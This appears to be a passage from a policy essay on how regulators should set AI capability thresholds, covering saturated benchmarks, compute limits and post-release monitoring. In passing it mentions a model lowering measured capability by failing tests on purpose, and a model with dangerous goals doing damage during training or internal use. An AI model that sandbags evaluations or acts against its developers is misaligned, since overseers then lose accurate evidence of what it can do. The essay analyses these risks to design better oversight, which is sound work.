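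But a company can state an assumption clearly and still be wrong. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that nobody can currently justify some of the most important assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear before dangerous abilities do. A regulator that required justification might have to block most releases, but accepting any stated assumption would give it little more than documentation. The proposal therefore needs a rule for assumptions that are stated but unsupported, and the natural one is to treat the threshold as unresolved.

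Another proposal is to retire saturated tests. Akhtar and colleagues recommend managing tests over a life cycle instead of relying on fixed lists. They want developers to report uncertainty and how closely the top scores cluster, and they suggest a public index that tracks saturation in real time. Speed matters because the three state laws let developers go a year between reviews of their frameworks, and a benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro can become outdated in less time.

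If companies can retire saturated tests, a company could drop a test just after a model passes it and then have no bad result to report. A better rule would stop the company from counting full marks towards a claim that a model is below a threshold, but require it to keep publishing the score as a lower bound on the model's capability. Until it had a harder test, the company would report its finding as "unresolved".

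Regulators could also require companies to treat an unresolved threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. Apart from the unequal consequences of the two possible errors, the best argument for this is its effect on testing. If unresolved thresholds count as uncrossed, a company can avoid the safeguards by keeping an easy, saturated test suite, and it risks discovering that it needs them if it builds a harder one. If they count as crossed, the company has a reason to build a harder test, because it could show that the safeguards are unnecessary.

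The main objection is that the rule may end up covering every new frontier model. Once tests saturate, every such model has an unresolved threshold, so they all need the strictest safeguards and the threshold no longer separates them. Legitimate users then face more refusals, and developers that can't afford to write harder tests suffer most. For the highest thresholds, the required safeguards may not exist yet, in which case the rule amounts to a ban. A ban may be right for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but lawmakers should adopt it openly rather than let it result from a lack of harder tests. For lower thresholds, a reasonable compromise would be to apply safeguards at once and lift them when the company produces a test that the model fails or an argument that an outside reviewer accepts.

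Some triggers don't need a test score. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that the EU treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, though the EU may change this limit. The three states use 10²⁶. A company can calculate this figure before training starts, and a model can't lower it by failing tests on purpose. California has also told its Department of Technology to aim for definitions that companies can apply in advance and outsiders can verify.

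Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, though, and it gets worse with time. If methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both limits. The state laws count compute used for later fine-tuning, but a model can also gain abilities from better tools, which need no training. In July 2025 the European limit already covered every frontier model, so it can identify which companies have to run tests but can't distinguish between frontier models any better than a saturated benchmark can.

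Measurements of real-world use avoid the ceiling, because users bring harder tasks as models improve. The European code requires providers to monitor their models after release, for instance by collecting reports from users or searching for known malware. But this evidence arrives late, and a lack of incidents is less reassuring than it seems. If a provider observes 10,000 attempts at misuse and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or 300 successes in a million attempts. Safeguards that stop misuse also hide what the model could do without them.

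Real use is a better trigger for thresholds about AI research, because a company can watch its own staff work with a model before anyone else has it. California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model with dangerous goals could do damage during training or internal use, before the company has finished measuring what it can do.
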